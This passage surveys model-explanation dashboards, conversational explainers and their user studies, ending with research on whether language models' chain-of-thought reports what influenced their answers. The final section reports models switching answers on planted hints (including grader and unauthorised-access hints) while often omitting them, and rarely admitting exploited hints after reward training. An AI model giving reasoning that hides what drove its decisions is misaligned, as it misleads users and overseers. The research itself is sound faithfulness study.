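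An ICE curve for capital gains resolves the puzzle. The network has learned that small gains go with low incomes and large gains with high ones, while zero is weak evidence of either. The tool's data summary shows that 90% of the values are zero, which may explain why. No single view would have been enough, and the curve alone could have misled users because the tool computes it at only 10 evenly spaced values by default. If gains run from zero to $100,000, those values are about $11,000 apart, and a dip near $3,411 can fall between the first two. Users can set a narrower range if they have a reason to look there.

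The "most similar person" is the tool's version of a counterfactual explanation. Instead of constructing an artificial input, the tool searches the dataset for the nearest record with a different outcome. Its default distance between records $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b)=\sum_{j\ \text{numeric}}\frac{|a_j-b_j|}{\sigma_j}+\sum_{j\ \text{categorical},\ a_j\neq b_j}p_j,$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation and $p_j$ is the probability that two random records have the same value for that feature. A difference in a feature that rarely varies therefore counts for more.

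This choice affects what the loan officer sees. Half the applicants have a high income and half have a recent loan, so a difference in either feature counts as 0.5. A refused high earner without a recent loan and a refused low earner with one are then equally close to the approved applicant. If only one applicant in ten had a recent loan, a difference in that feature would count as 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²). The tool would then show the low earner, and the officer would again not see that the loan matters.

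Users can examine a model's fairness by splitting the data by one or two features and comparing error rates between the groups. They can also have the tool adjust each group's approval threshold to meet a chosen definition of fairness. One option, demographic parity, requires the model to select a similar share of every group. In the census example, this meant a higher threshold for men and a lower one for women.

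Wexler and colleagues report three examples of real use. In one, a machine-learning researcher loaded 2,000 cases from a model already in service and noticed that the curve for one feature was flat in every case checked. A bug had kept that feature from reaching the model. In another, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement and found that one had been trained on data with the first and last measurements swapped. The usual error rates had looked reasonable because the test data contained the same mistake.

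In the third case, students at MIT trained a model on records of street stops by the Boston police to predict whether officers would frisk the person. For many stops, the nearest counterfactual was identical except for the officer's ID and the date and time. The students hadn't planned to study individual officers, but they concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race. This conclusion applies to their model, which only approximates the department's decisions.

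These cases are good evidence that exploration can expose faults that accuracy figures miss. They don't show how often this happens, because the tool's developers chose the cases and had no comparison group using other methods.

### Which dashboards are still maintained?

Development of the What-If Tool has largely stopped. According to RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool*, its latest release dates from October 2021, and its developers made only six changes to the main code between January 2022 and February 2025. PyPI's *witwidget*, the download page for the version that runs in programming notebooks, still offers that release. TensorBoard, where many people used the tool, now labels it unsupported and redirects users to a successor because the old version caused compatibility errors.

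That successor began as the Language Interpretability Tool. Tenney et al. (2020) used it to examine models that classify the sentiment of a text, generate text, or identify whom a pronoun refers to, and to check for gender bias. Users edit a sentence instead of an applicant's income, for example by changing "he" to "she" or the present tense to the past, and see whether the output changes. The tool can also generate such variants automatically and highlight the words that influenced an output.

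The name changed when the tool began to support images and tables. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, the project page of the Google research group behind both tools, says a small team is actively developing it. However, the package tracker ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* lists the latest release as almost two years old. Work may have continued since then, but people who install the standard package don't receive it.

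Explainer Dashboard is for data scientists who work with tables. According to its documentation, two lines of code produce an interactive website with SHAP values, partial dependence plots, interaction effects and the individual trees of a random forest. The directory ecosyste.ms also lists what-if analysis as a function. Of the three tools, it has the most recent release, version 0.5.2 from January 2026, which *oegedijk/explainerdashboard* (2026) describes as mostly compatibility fixes. A lender that wants to use a dashboard for years needs such fixes because the underlying software keeps changing.

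Getting started still takes technical skill. Wexler and colleagues first hoped the What-If Tool would reach journalists and activists, but its users turned out to be people with machine-learning experience, partly because it requires a trained model and a dataset. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) also notes that connecting the tool to a model requires programming. Someone who has been refused a loan has neither the model nor the data, so they can explore only what the lender chooses to put online.

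### A grammar for the next question

Users can't tell from a screen full of charts where to begin. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, try to solve this by setting out which explanation can usefully follow which. They sort explanations by what each one describes (one case, the whole model or the data) and how it does so. An explanation can divide an output or a measure of accuracy among the features, trace how the output changes with one feature, or show how common each value is.

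The rules connecting these types form a formal grammar, which defines the permitted sequences. For example, after seeing the attributions for one case, the user can select a feature to view its ICE curve, or look at the features' importance across all cases. From an ICE curve, they can move to the partial dependence plot or a histogram of the feature.

Baniecki and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the market value of footballers in a video game. The model's estimate for Cristiano Ronaldo is 38 million euros, and his attributions show that age is the only feature lowering it. His ICE curve for age shows that the estimate at the most favourable age is more than three times that at the least favourable. The histogram gives reason for caution, because most players in the data are younger than Ronaldo, so the model had few examples of players his age to learn from.

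The analyst next checks the partial dependence plot, which shows that the estimate falls with age for players in general. But younger players may also be less skilled, so the analyst compares the plot with the average recorded values at each age. The last of the six questions is which features matter most across all players.

Two of the three researchers had already built modelStudio, a free program that computes these explanations in advance and saves them as a web page. Colleagues can open the page without installing anything and switch between cases. However, they can explore only what the program has already computed. An ICE curve shows how the prediction changes as one feature of a prepared case varies, but testing a new combination of changes requires running the model.

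The grammar describes the permitted steps, and the user chooses among them. In the loan session, the officer could follow it from the attribution to the applicant's ICE curve and then to the partial dependence plot, and see that the plot and the curve run in opposite directions. The officer would still have to realise that this disagreement points to an interaction, and that income is the feature to check.

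### Editing the model itself

Exploring a model sometimes reveals a fault that the user wants to correct. Correcting an opaque model usually means changing the data and retraining. Users can repair additive models such as the Explainable Boosting Machine more directly by editing their curves, because the model makes its predictions by adding up the values of those curves.

GAM Changer, which Wang, Kale and colleagues presented in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), lets people edit these curves, which belong to generalised additive models (GAMs), on screen. Suppose a lender's curve for income has a spike at 30,000 euros because a clerk entered that figure whenever the income was missing. The user can select the spike, smooth it and see how the edit changes the model's accuracy, overall and for the affected applicants. Physicians have used the tool on models that predict the risk of dying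 from pneumonia or sepsis. Seven data scientists who evaluated it found it easy to use, but such a small test gives little evidence about whether these edits make models better.

A user who edits a model can damage it, for example by flattening a strange-looking pattern that reflects a real risk, or by moving a curve to favour certain applicants. A drop in accuracy isn't a reliable sign of a bad edit, because correcting a bias in the records can also lower accuracy on those records. GAM Changer keeps a history of edits, so a second person can review each one and the reason for it.

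### What happens when people use these tools

Enthusiasm for visual exploration remains strong. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) propose a new discipline and make interactive and visual tools, intended to improve people's decisions, one of its four pillars. There is less evidence that such tools improve decisions than their number would suggest.

Baniecki and colleagues tested their approach on 30 people, mostly university students with some experience of machine learning. The participants examined predictions of acute kidney injury in 12 hospital patients with COVID-19 and judged whether each prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. For every patient, the first screen showed one attribution chart, the second added an ICE curve for the most important feature, and the third added Shapley values and another ICE curve.

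| | First screen | Second screen | Third screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| Answers given as "definitely" | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% |

Some of the improvement came from a drop in "I don't know" answers, from 12.8% to 5.2%. Among the other answers, the share that were correct still rose from about 60% to 69%. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came with the first ICE curve, while confidence kept growing on the third screen. For one patient, accuracy rose from 10% to 53% on the second screen, then fell to 33% on the third. Of the 21 people who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of analysing so many explanations.

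The experiment supports showing an attribution beside an ICE curve, as Molnar recommends. It is weak evidence that interaction helps, because participants saw fixed screens in a fixed order and couldn't edit anything. They also judged each patient three times, and the experiment had no control group to show how much the extra time helped.

Two other experiments did compare interactive with static explanations, with different results. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Those who could change an applicant's data and watch the result understood the algorithm better, but took longer. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*, measured how well people made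 decisions with an AI's help. Participants found the AI's assistance more useful when the explanations were interactive, but their decisions improved little, and the interaction may have reinforced their biases. The two findings are compatible, because people can understand an algorithm better without making better decisions with its advice.

Even data scientists, the people best prepared to use dashboards, can misread them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more as they used SHAP and the charts of additive models from the InterpretML package. The researchers had planted faults in the data that these tools should help users find. For example, they replaced some people's ages with 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. Some participants explained such patterns away instead of investigating them. Few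 could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much.

Healthcare workers have the advantage of knowing what the data should look like. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) presents a dashboard that combines feature importance, similar patients and comparisons with the wider data. In the study, 45 healthcare professionals and 51 patients assessed how useful, understandable and trustworthy each type of explanation was. Both groups wanted several types together when choosing steps to reduce a patient's risk, though the study mainly collected opinions.

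Bhattacharya's later experiments came closer to measuring results. In a system called EXMOS, healthcare professionals used explanations to find and correct problems in a model's training data. A study with 70 participants, followed by interviews with 30 more, found that explanations of the model alone gave them little guidance on what to change. Combining charts about the model with charts about the data worked best. In another study, with 74 participants, people improved the model significantly when they selected and corrected the data by hand, but not when they relied on automatic corrections. Exploration helped here because it let the professionals apply knowledge that the model lacked.

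### Where exploration goes wrong

The two-feature loan model is unusually easy to explore because four scores describe it completely. A model with 20 features has 20 ICE curves for each applicant and 190 pairs of features that might interact. No screen can show them all, so users look at the features they already suspect or those at the top of an importance ranking. The recent loan has zero attribution for this applicant, so it would be at the bottom of such a ranking. A flat ICE curve doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature either, since the feature may matter once another one changes.

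Searching more widely produces more false alarms. If an auditor checks 190 groups for an unusual error rate, and chance alone makes one group in 20 look unusual, about ten will stand out even in a perfectly fair model. Anything found by browsing therefore needs to be checked on cases the auditor hasn't yet seen.

Edited records, like the artificial ones behind LIME and SHAP, may describe people who can't exist. If a user doubles an applicant's income but leaves the debt-to-income ratio unchanged, the dashboard will still return a score. A histogram, as in the footballer example, shows which values are rare but not which combinations of common values are impossible. The What-If Tool's nearest counterfactual avoids this problem by using a real record, though the person it describes may differ from the applicant in several ways.

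Interactive features can make a tool harder to use. In an early version of the What-If Tool, changing an approval threshold immediately rearranged all the dots. Users found the constant movement and the delay confusing, although data analysts usually consider such links between views good design. Wexler and colleagues replaced the dots in that part of the tool with simpler tables and curves. Data size is also a constraint, since an ordinary laptop could handle about 100,000 rows of a table but only around 2,000 small images.

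Users must know which view answers their question, and this is the hardest limit to design away. Many people who tried the What-If Tool had never seen partial dependence plots or counterfactuals before, so its developers added extensive explanations inside the program. A loan officer who wants to know whether the recent loan made a difference has to translate that question into "edit the record" or "open the ICE curve", and will reach the wrong conclusion by choosing the attribution chart instead. Conversational explainers try to do this translation for the user.

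## Does questioning a model in plain language work better than a dashboard?

A conversational explainer lets a loan officer type a question instead of working out which chart answers it. It runs the same methods as a dashboard, such as Shapley values, counterfactuals and reruns of the model on edited data. If it works better, it must be because people reach the right method more often or understand the result more easily.

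### From a question to an answer

Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond one-shot explanations*, reviewed systems of this kind and derived a common architecture from the literature. In the systems discussed here, a language model turns the question into a command that names an explanation method and the case to explain. A program runs that method on the predictive model, and either the program or the language model puts the result into words. The language model plays no part in scoring the applicant.

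The officer might type, "Did the recent loan matter for this applicant?" This question can mean two things, and each has a different answer for the loan model from the first section.

| Step | Read as "How much did the loan contribute?" | Read as "What if there had been no loan?" |
|---|---|---|
| Method selected | Shapley values | Rerun the model without the loan |
| Result | Income +0.20, recent loan 0.00 | The score falls from 0.70 to 0.50 |
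| Answer in words | The recent loan contributed nothing | Without the loan, the lender would have refused |

Both answers report the results correctly. The software, not the officer, now chooses between the two methods, and someone who sees only the final sentence may not realise there was a choice.

### A trained parser and function calling

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known conversational explainers. TalkToModel sets up a small programming language for each dataset, with operations such as selecting a group of records, changing a feature, listing the most important features and finding counterfactuals. In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients older than 30, and what would happen if their body mass index rose by 10. TalkToModel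 selects those patients, runs the model, changes the index and runs the model again. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

A parser translates the questions into commands. Slack and colleagues built it by training T5, a language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. For each dataset, they generated 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands by filling templates with the dataset's feature names. While the parser writes a command, the software blocks anything that the programming language doesn't allow at that point. Every command therefore runs, even if it doesn't match what the user asked.

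TalkToModel also chooses between explanation methods. When a user asks which features matter, it computes LIME explanations with four different neighbourhood widths and one KernelSHAP explanation. It gives each of them the score

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m_k)\bigr|,$$

where $m_k$ marks the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest, $\epsilon_n$ is random noise added to those features, $N$ is 10,000 and $K$ is half the number of features. If an explanation has found the features that matter most near this case, disturbing them should move the model's output a long way. The user sees the explanation with the highest score.

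This score depends only on the order of the features. For the loan applicant, a LIME-style formula with a narrow neighbourhood gave income +0.30 and the loan +0.10, while KernelSHAP gave income +0.20 and the loan zero. Both rank income first, so they score the same, although only the first would show the officer that the loan counted. TalkToModel breaks such ties by choosing the explanation whose ranking changes less when the input changes slightly, regardless of what the officer asked.

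To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid crowd workers to rephrase them. The best version produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of the questions about diabetes, 66.4% of those about criminal reoffending and 63.5% of those about German credit applicants. Accuracy fell to 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%, respectively, on questions that needed a combination of operations missing from the parser's training examples.

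In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) replaced the trained parser with function calling, a feature of recent large language models. The developer writes a structured description of each available function, including its name, purpose and inputs. The language model receives these descriptions with the question and the earlier conversation, and replies with the functions to run and the values to use. If a user has just looked at record 38 and asks what the prediction is and how to change it, the language model should request both a prediction and a set of counterfactuals for that record. The developers adapted the assistant from electricity use to heart disease by rewriting the descriptions, without training a new parser.

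Krjutškov and colleagues report that the best of four language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selected exactly the right functions for 94% of one set of 100 questions and 93% of another. They present this as a large improvement on TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the two systems answered different questions about different data. TalkToModel's parser also had to assemble commands from small operations, while their assistant chooses from 20 ready-made functions. Language models wrote 80 of the 100 questions in each set, and the team checked these by hand. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 mini scored between 74% and 79% on the same sets, so function calling alone doesn't guarantee better results than a trained parser.

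Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) report a harder test in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*. They wrote or generated 343 requests to the heart-disease version, including 97 for which the right response was to run no function and either ask for clarification or explain a limit. The best of six language models, a version of Gemma 4, got 89.8% of all requests right. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got 86.9%, but ran a function in about a third of the cases where it should have run none. It also responded correctly in only 2 of the 15 cases where a request conflicted with the earlier conversation.

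When the user hadn't named a patient, two of the other models sometimes explained patient 0 or patient 1 without comment. At a lender, the same error would give a loan officer a correct explanation of the wrong applicant's score. The explanation would look as trustworthy as any other unless the screen also showed whose record the software had used.

### An assistant that never sees the results

The heart-disease version of the Explainability Assistant follows a rule its developers call "Zero-Leakage". In each turn, the language model may produce only a list of functions to run and a short description of what it is about to do. The hospital's own computer runs the functions and inserts the results into prepared templates. The model never receives those results, even in later turns.

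The rule keeps patient records and explanations from reaching the outside company that runs the language model, and it prevents the language model from misreporting or inventing results. TalkToModel's templates likewise keep invented figures out of its answers. The assistant also shows the functions it has chosen, so a careful user can spot a misread question and rephrase it.

The protection has a gap, because the question itself still goes to the outside company, including any patient details a doctor types into it, such as age and symptoms. The energy version that Krjutškov and colleagues describe is also less strict, since it can optionally send summarised results.

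The rule also limits the conversation. The language model can't flag an odd result, use the output to correct a wrong choice of function, or pick one answer out of a table. A participant in the heart-disease study complained that the assistant tended to return ranked tables when asked for the single most important factor. In the loan example, a language model given both the loan's zero attribution and the drop to 0.50 could point out that they seem to conflict and explain why, but its explanation might be wrong and sound just as confident.

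A hospital that ran a language model on its own computers could give it the results without sending them outside the hospital. That would solve the privacy problem but bring back the risk of invented or distorted answers.

### Finding an answer

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with Explainer Dashboard, the point-and-click tool from the previous section. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant used the two tools in random order, answering five questions about a diabetes model with each.

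| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning specialists: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning specialists: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

Healthcare workers answered about 49% of the questions correctly with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel, counting unanswered questions as failures. The median time per question was 159 seconds with the dashboard and 76 with TalkToModel. Differences this large are rare in research on explanations and are hard to attribute to chance or to the order in which the workers used the tools.

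Both tools could directly answer the study's questions, such as whether glucose was more important than age for one patient's prediction. The study therefore measured how well people could find an explanation, but a person can copy the right answer without knowing what "important" means.

The dashboard's layout may also explain part of the gain. Nearly half of the mistakes people made with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer them, users had to open the right tab, switch to explanations of single cases, select the record and compare the features. A clearer screen might have prevented many of these errors.

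Among the healthcare workers, 82% found the conversation easier to use than the dashboard, and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Only 7 of the 13 specialists said they would be more likely to use it, even though they had answered more accurately with it. One specialist said they would almost always rather look at the data than accept an answer that arrives within seconds.

Krjutškov and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three energy specialists. All three preferred the assistant, and together they answered 15 of 15 questions correctly with it and 14 of 15 with the dashboard. The scores differ by only one answer, and everyone used the dashboard first, so they had already practised on similar questions before using the assistant.

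Barbu and colleagues' heart-disease study also compared the assistant with Explainer Dashboard, and varied the order in which participants used them. Both interfaces explained the same decision tree with the same methods. The team recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose questionnaires suggested they had used AI improperly or otherwise taken part dishonestly for the payment. The remaining five were practitioners and students in fields such as radiotherapy, public health and physiotherapy.

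The clearest difference again concerned local and global explanations. With the assistant, four of the five participants correctly named the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. When they answered the same question about another patient on the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients. Two of them wrote that they weren't sure whether the question meant the one patient or all patients. The assistant avoided this confusion by answering about the patient in the question. That is an advantage, but a dashboard could do the same by hiding the global chart when a user opens a patient's record.

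The conversation confused one participant in a different way. When asked to describe the model, they named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that handled the chat, instead of the decision tree that made the predictions. Someone who makes this mistake may judge a heart-disease prediction by the quality of the chatbot's writing.

Participants rated the assistant higher for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, by a median of two points on a five-point scale. They rated the two tools about equally for trust and future use. The researchers interviewed three participants, who all wanted a single tool with both a chat and charts. Barbu and Krjutškov had also built the assistant, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success, but a study of five people can't show what most clinicians would prefer.

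Barbu and colleagues mention a tool by Samimi and colleagues that explains diabetes risk through both charts and conversation. In a study with 30 healthcare professionals, the conversation helped them understand the model's assessments more clearly, but the study didn't compare it with a dashboard.

Some obstacles in the heart-disease study had little to do with the interface. A participant from primary care in Estonia pointed out that family doctors there don't have one of the model's inputs, the number of major blood vessels visible on a particular scan. They also record cholesterol in different units from those on the screen.

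### Predicting the model and finding its errors

People who find answers quickly don't necessarily learn how a model behaves. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking laypeople to predict a model's output before and after they studied explanations. The model estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report with all the explanations, while the other clicked on prepared questions and saw the answers in a chat window.

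The groups began at about the same level, but the people who had chosen their own questions later predicted the model's outputs better (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that a random member of this group would outscore a random reader of the report about 65% of the time. However, the people who chose their questions didn't feel they understood the model any better, and they weren't more confident in their final predictions.

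Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of their 200 participants. They excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks, or justified their final answers with a feature the researchers had made up, which had no effect on the prediction. The last rule is questionable because someone who relies on an irrelevant feature may have paid attention but misunderstood the model. After the exclusions, the two groups had 54 and 53 people, which suggests that the exclusions didn't fall mainly on one group.

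In the chat group, the participants who improved most asked more questions, especially about what would happen if one feature changed. They often began with the most important features and then examined them one at a time. Yet participants rated these what-if answers as the least useful kind. More motivated people may both ask more and learn more, so the questions may not have caused the learning.

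Mindlin and colleagues deliberately left language processing out of this experiment to avoid misread questions, so participants didn't type any. Their result therefore supports letting people choose what to look at, which a dashboard also does, but the experiment didn't test whether plain language itself helps.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of free conversation. Its 42 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals with help from an Explainable Boosting Machine. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible, such as one showing higher demand in strong wind. Everyone saw the curves. One group could also question an assistant based on a large language model, while the other could read answers to common questions.

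After 16 practice cases with feedback, the researchers removed the assistance and tested what people had learned.

| | Conversation | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the model's behaviour | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 by guessing |
| Correct answers about where the model goes wrong | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model |

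None of the differences between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.63, 0.55 and 0.64). Both groups made better predictions than the faulty model, but the experiment can't show whether either form of assistance helped, because it had no group without assistance. The feedback or ordinary knowledge about cycling could explain the improvement.

A sample of 42 people is too small to support Kruschel and colleagues' expectation that a much larger one would not substantially change the result. If the groups were equal in size, the gap in understanding is about 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.6 either way, so conversation could have helped a good deal or done some harm. For comparison, the average benefit of adding explanations to AI advice was only 0.09 in Haag's meta-analysis.

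The team suggests that the results were similar because people made little use of the assistance, the task may have been too simple to raise many questions, and the model's curves were already readable. They are planning a larger study and want it to include an opaque model, for which conversation might be more useful, and a group without assistance.

### Deciding with a chatbot's help

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants made a decision from 11 facts, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision. The AI was right 70% of the time.

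The researchers divided participants into five groups of 61 or 62. One group received only the AI's advice. The others could also consult five explanation methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and partial dependence plots, through one of four interfaces. The first was a dashboard with a tab for each method. The second was a scripted dialogue in which people selected questions with buttons and menus. The third used the same dialogue to challenge people's own criteria. The fourth was a GPT-4 agent that accepted typed questions, chose a method and wrote an answer based on the result.

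In the table, RAIR measures how often people switched to the AI's right answer when their own was wrong, and RSR measures how often they kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong.

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | RAIR | RSR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 min |
| Scripted dialogue | 67% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 min |
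| Dialogue that challenged criteria | 64% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 min |
| Language-model agent | 63% | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 min |

Participants could have reached 70% accuracy by accepting every suggestion, but no group did that well, and the differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.059). All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI more often than the advice-only group did, and were significantly worse at keeping their own right answers. Only the scripted dialogue significantly increased how often people switched to the AI's right answers, compared with advice alone.

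When the AI contradicted their right answer, people who used the language-model agent kept that answer only about one time in nine, significantly less often than people who used the dashboard. People who used the scripted dialogue didn't differ significantly from dashboard users on any of these measures of reliance.

RAIR and RSR add up to less than 1 in every group, and to only 0.59 with the agent. Taken literally, these sums mean that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, but they are less reliable than the comparison between groups. Both measures are averages of individual participants' ratios, and an AI that is right on 70% of ten cases gives each person at most three chances to resist a wrong suggestion.

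He and colleagues found no significant difference in reported understanding between the dashboard and the two scripted dialogues, and concluded that they had no support for their hypothesis about understanding. On trust, people with the dashboard or a scripted dialogue rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the conversational groups did not differ significantly from the dashboard group. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

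The agent's users scored significantly lower than the other three groups that received explanations on the study's objective measure of understanding. The measure compares the three features that people named as most important to their own decisions with SHAP's ranking for the same applicant. A low score can mean that someone misunderstood the model or that they judged the applicant on other grounds. SHAP may also rank a decisive feature last, as it did with the recent loan, so an officer who correctly named the loan would lose points.

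The dialogue that challenged people's criteria drew on a proposal called evaluative AI, in which a system offers evidence for and against a person's own judgement instead of arguing for its recommendation. After the first decision, participants named the three features that had influenced them most. The dialogue then offered to show them how one of these features affects the model in general, or told them how their choices compared with the explanation on the screen. He and colleagues expected this to make people more critical, but found no significant difference in trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary scripted dialogue.

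The researchers suspect that fluent conversation strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth. The results fit this idea, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Unlike people using the scripted dialogue, those using the agent typed their own questions. They also received different text and spent longer on the task, and any of these differences could have affected their decisions. The team hadn't included the agent in the plan it registered before collecting data, so the finding needs confirmation in a new experiment.

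### Which comparisons support which conclusion?

The six experiments reach different verdicts partly because they compare conversation with different things and ask people to do different tasks.

| Study | People analysed | Compared with | Could people type questions? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | 58 | Dashboard | Yes | Find facts about a model |
| Krjutškov and colleagues | 3 | Dashboard, always first | Yes | Find facts about a model |
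| Barbu and colleagues | 5 | Dashboard | Yes | Find facts about a model |
| Mindlin and colleagues | 107 | Written report | No | Predict the model's output |
| Kruschel and colleagues | 42 | Written answers beside the same charts | Yes | Predict rentals, describe the model, find its errors |
| He and colleagues | 306 | Dashboard, and advice alone | Only with the language-model agent | Decide on loans |

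There is good evidence that plain-language questions work better than a dashboard for finding a particular fact. TalkToModel had a large advantage, and the two small studies with the Explainability Assistant also favoured conversation. But all three studies used Explainer Dashboard for comparison, so they can't show that conversation would work better than a dashboard with a clearer layout, or one that users had practised with.

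There is no comparable evidence that typing questions teaches people more about a model. The gain that Mindlin and colleagues found came from clicking on prepared questions, and they compared this with a static report. Kruschel and colleagues let people type questions, but they gave everyone the model's curves and tested too few people to detect a modest benefit.

Only He and colleagues compared how well people made decisions with a conversation and with a dashboard, and neither kind of conversation they tested led to significantly better decisions. TalkToModel halved the time people needed to find a stated fact, but in He and colleagues' study, the agent's users took nearly twice as long over their loan decisions as the dashboard's users. These results are compatible, because a loan officer has to work out which questions to ask, whereas Slack and colleagues supplied the questions. He and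 colleagues also required people in the conversations to view at least two explanations before moving on.

A lender could therefore add a chat window to help staff find the right chart, but has no good reason to expect better lending decisions from it. Whether an assistant interprets results or is restricted to templates may matter more than whether staff use chat or charts. He and colleagues observed the strongest overreliance with an agent that wrote its own account of the results. Nobody has yet measured reliance on the Explainability Assistant, whose language model never receives the results. An experiment comparing both versions, with the same explanations and some wrong advice, would show whether fluent wording causes the overreliance.

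## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

The conversational explainers in the previous section used a language model to describe another model's score. People also use language models to make the decision itself, for example by pasting in a loan application and asking whether to approve it. If they then ask why, they will get a fluent reply, but it may have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

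### Reasons given afterwards, and reasoning written beforehand

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and computes each one from all the text so far. If a loan officer asks for reasons after the model has answered "refuse", the model continues a text that already contains the refusal. It can therefore give a plausible reason for refusing such an applicant whether or not that reason affected its decision. Models learn to write reasons from human explanations and from people's ratings of their replies, and neither source shows what happened inside the model.

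A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer. If the model writes out an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, it can use that ratio when generating later tokens. But the model also uses the original application to generate the final word, so a detail that the reasoning never mentions, such as the applicant's name, can still change the decision. The model may also settle on an answer early and keep writing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that found this by measuring models' internal activity and called it "Reasoning Theater".

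Users may not see the original chain of thought, because a provider may publish a summary in its place. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, the provider's summary and the explanation on the user's screen. They warn that a summary can drop the hesitations and corrections in the raw text and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Their experiments don't measure how much a summary loses.

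### The hint test

Nobody can list everything that influenced a language model's answer, so researchers add one influence themselves and check whether the model reports it. Suppose the model refuses an applicant. The researchers resubmit the application with an extra line saying that a senior colleague favours approval, and the model approves it. If the model's reasoning mentions income and savings but not the colleague, it has left out something that changed the decision.

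*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biases in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues tested the reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. The effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks, so the written reasoning mattered much less in some than in others.

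The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). By Young's account, when the hint had changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When further training rewarded answers that exploited hints, models used hints more often but mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

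Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

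| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this option as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

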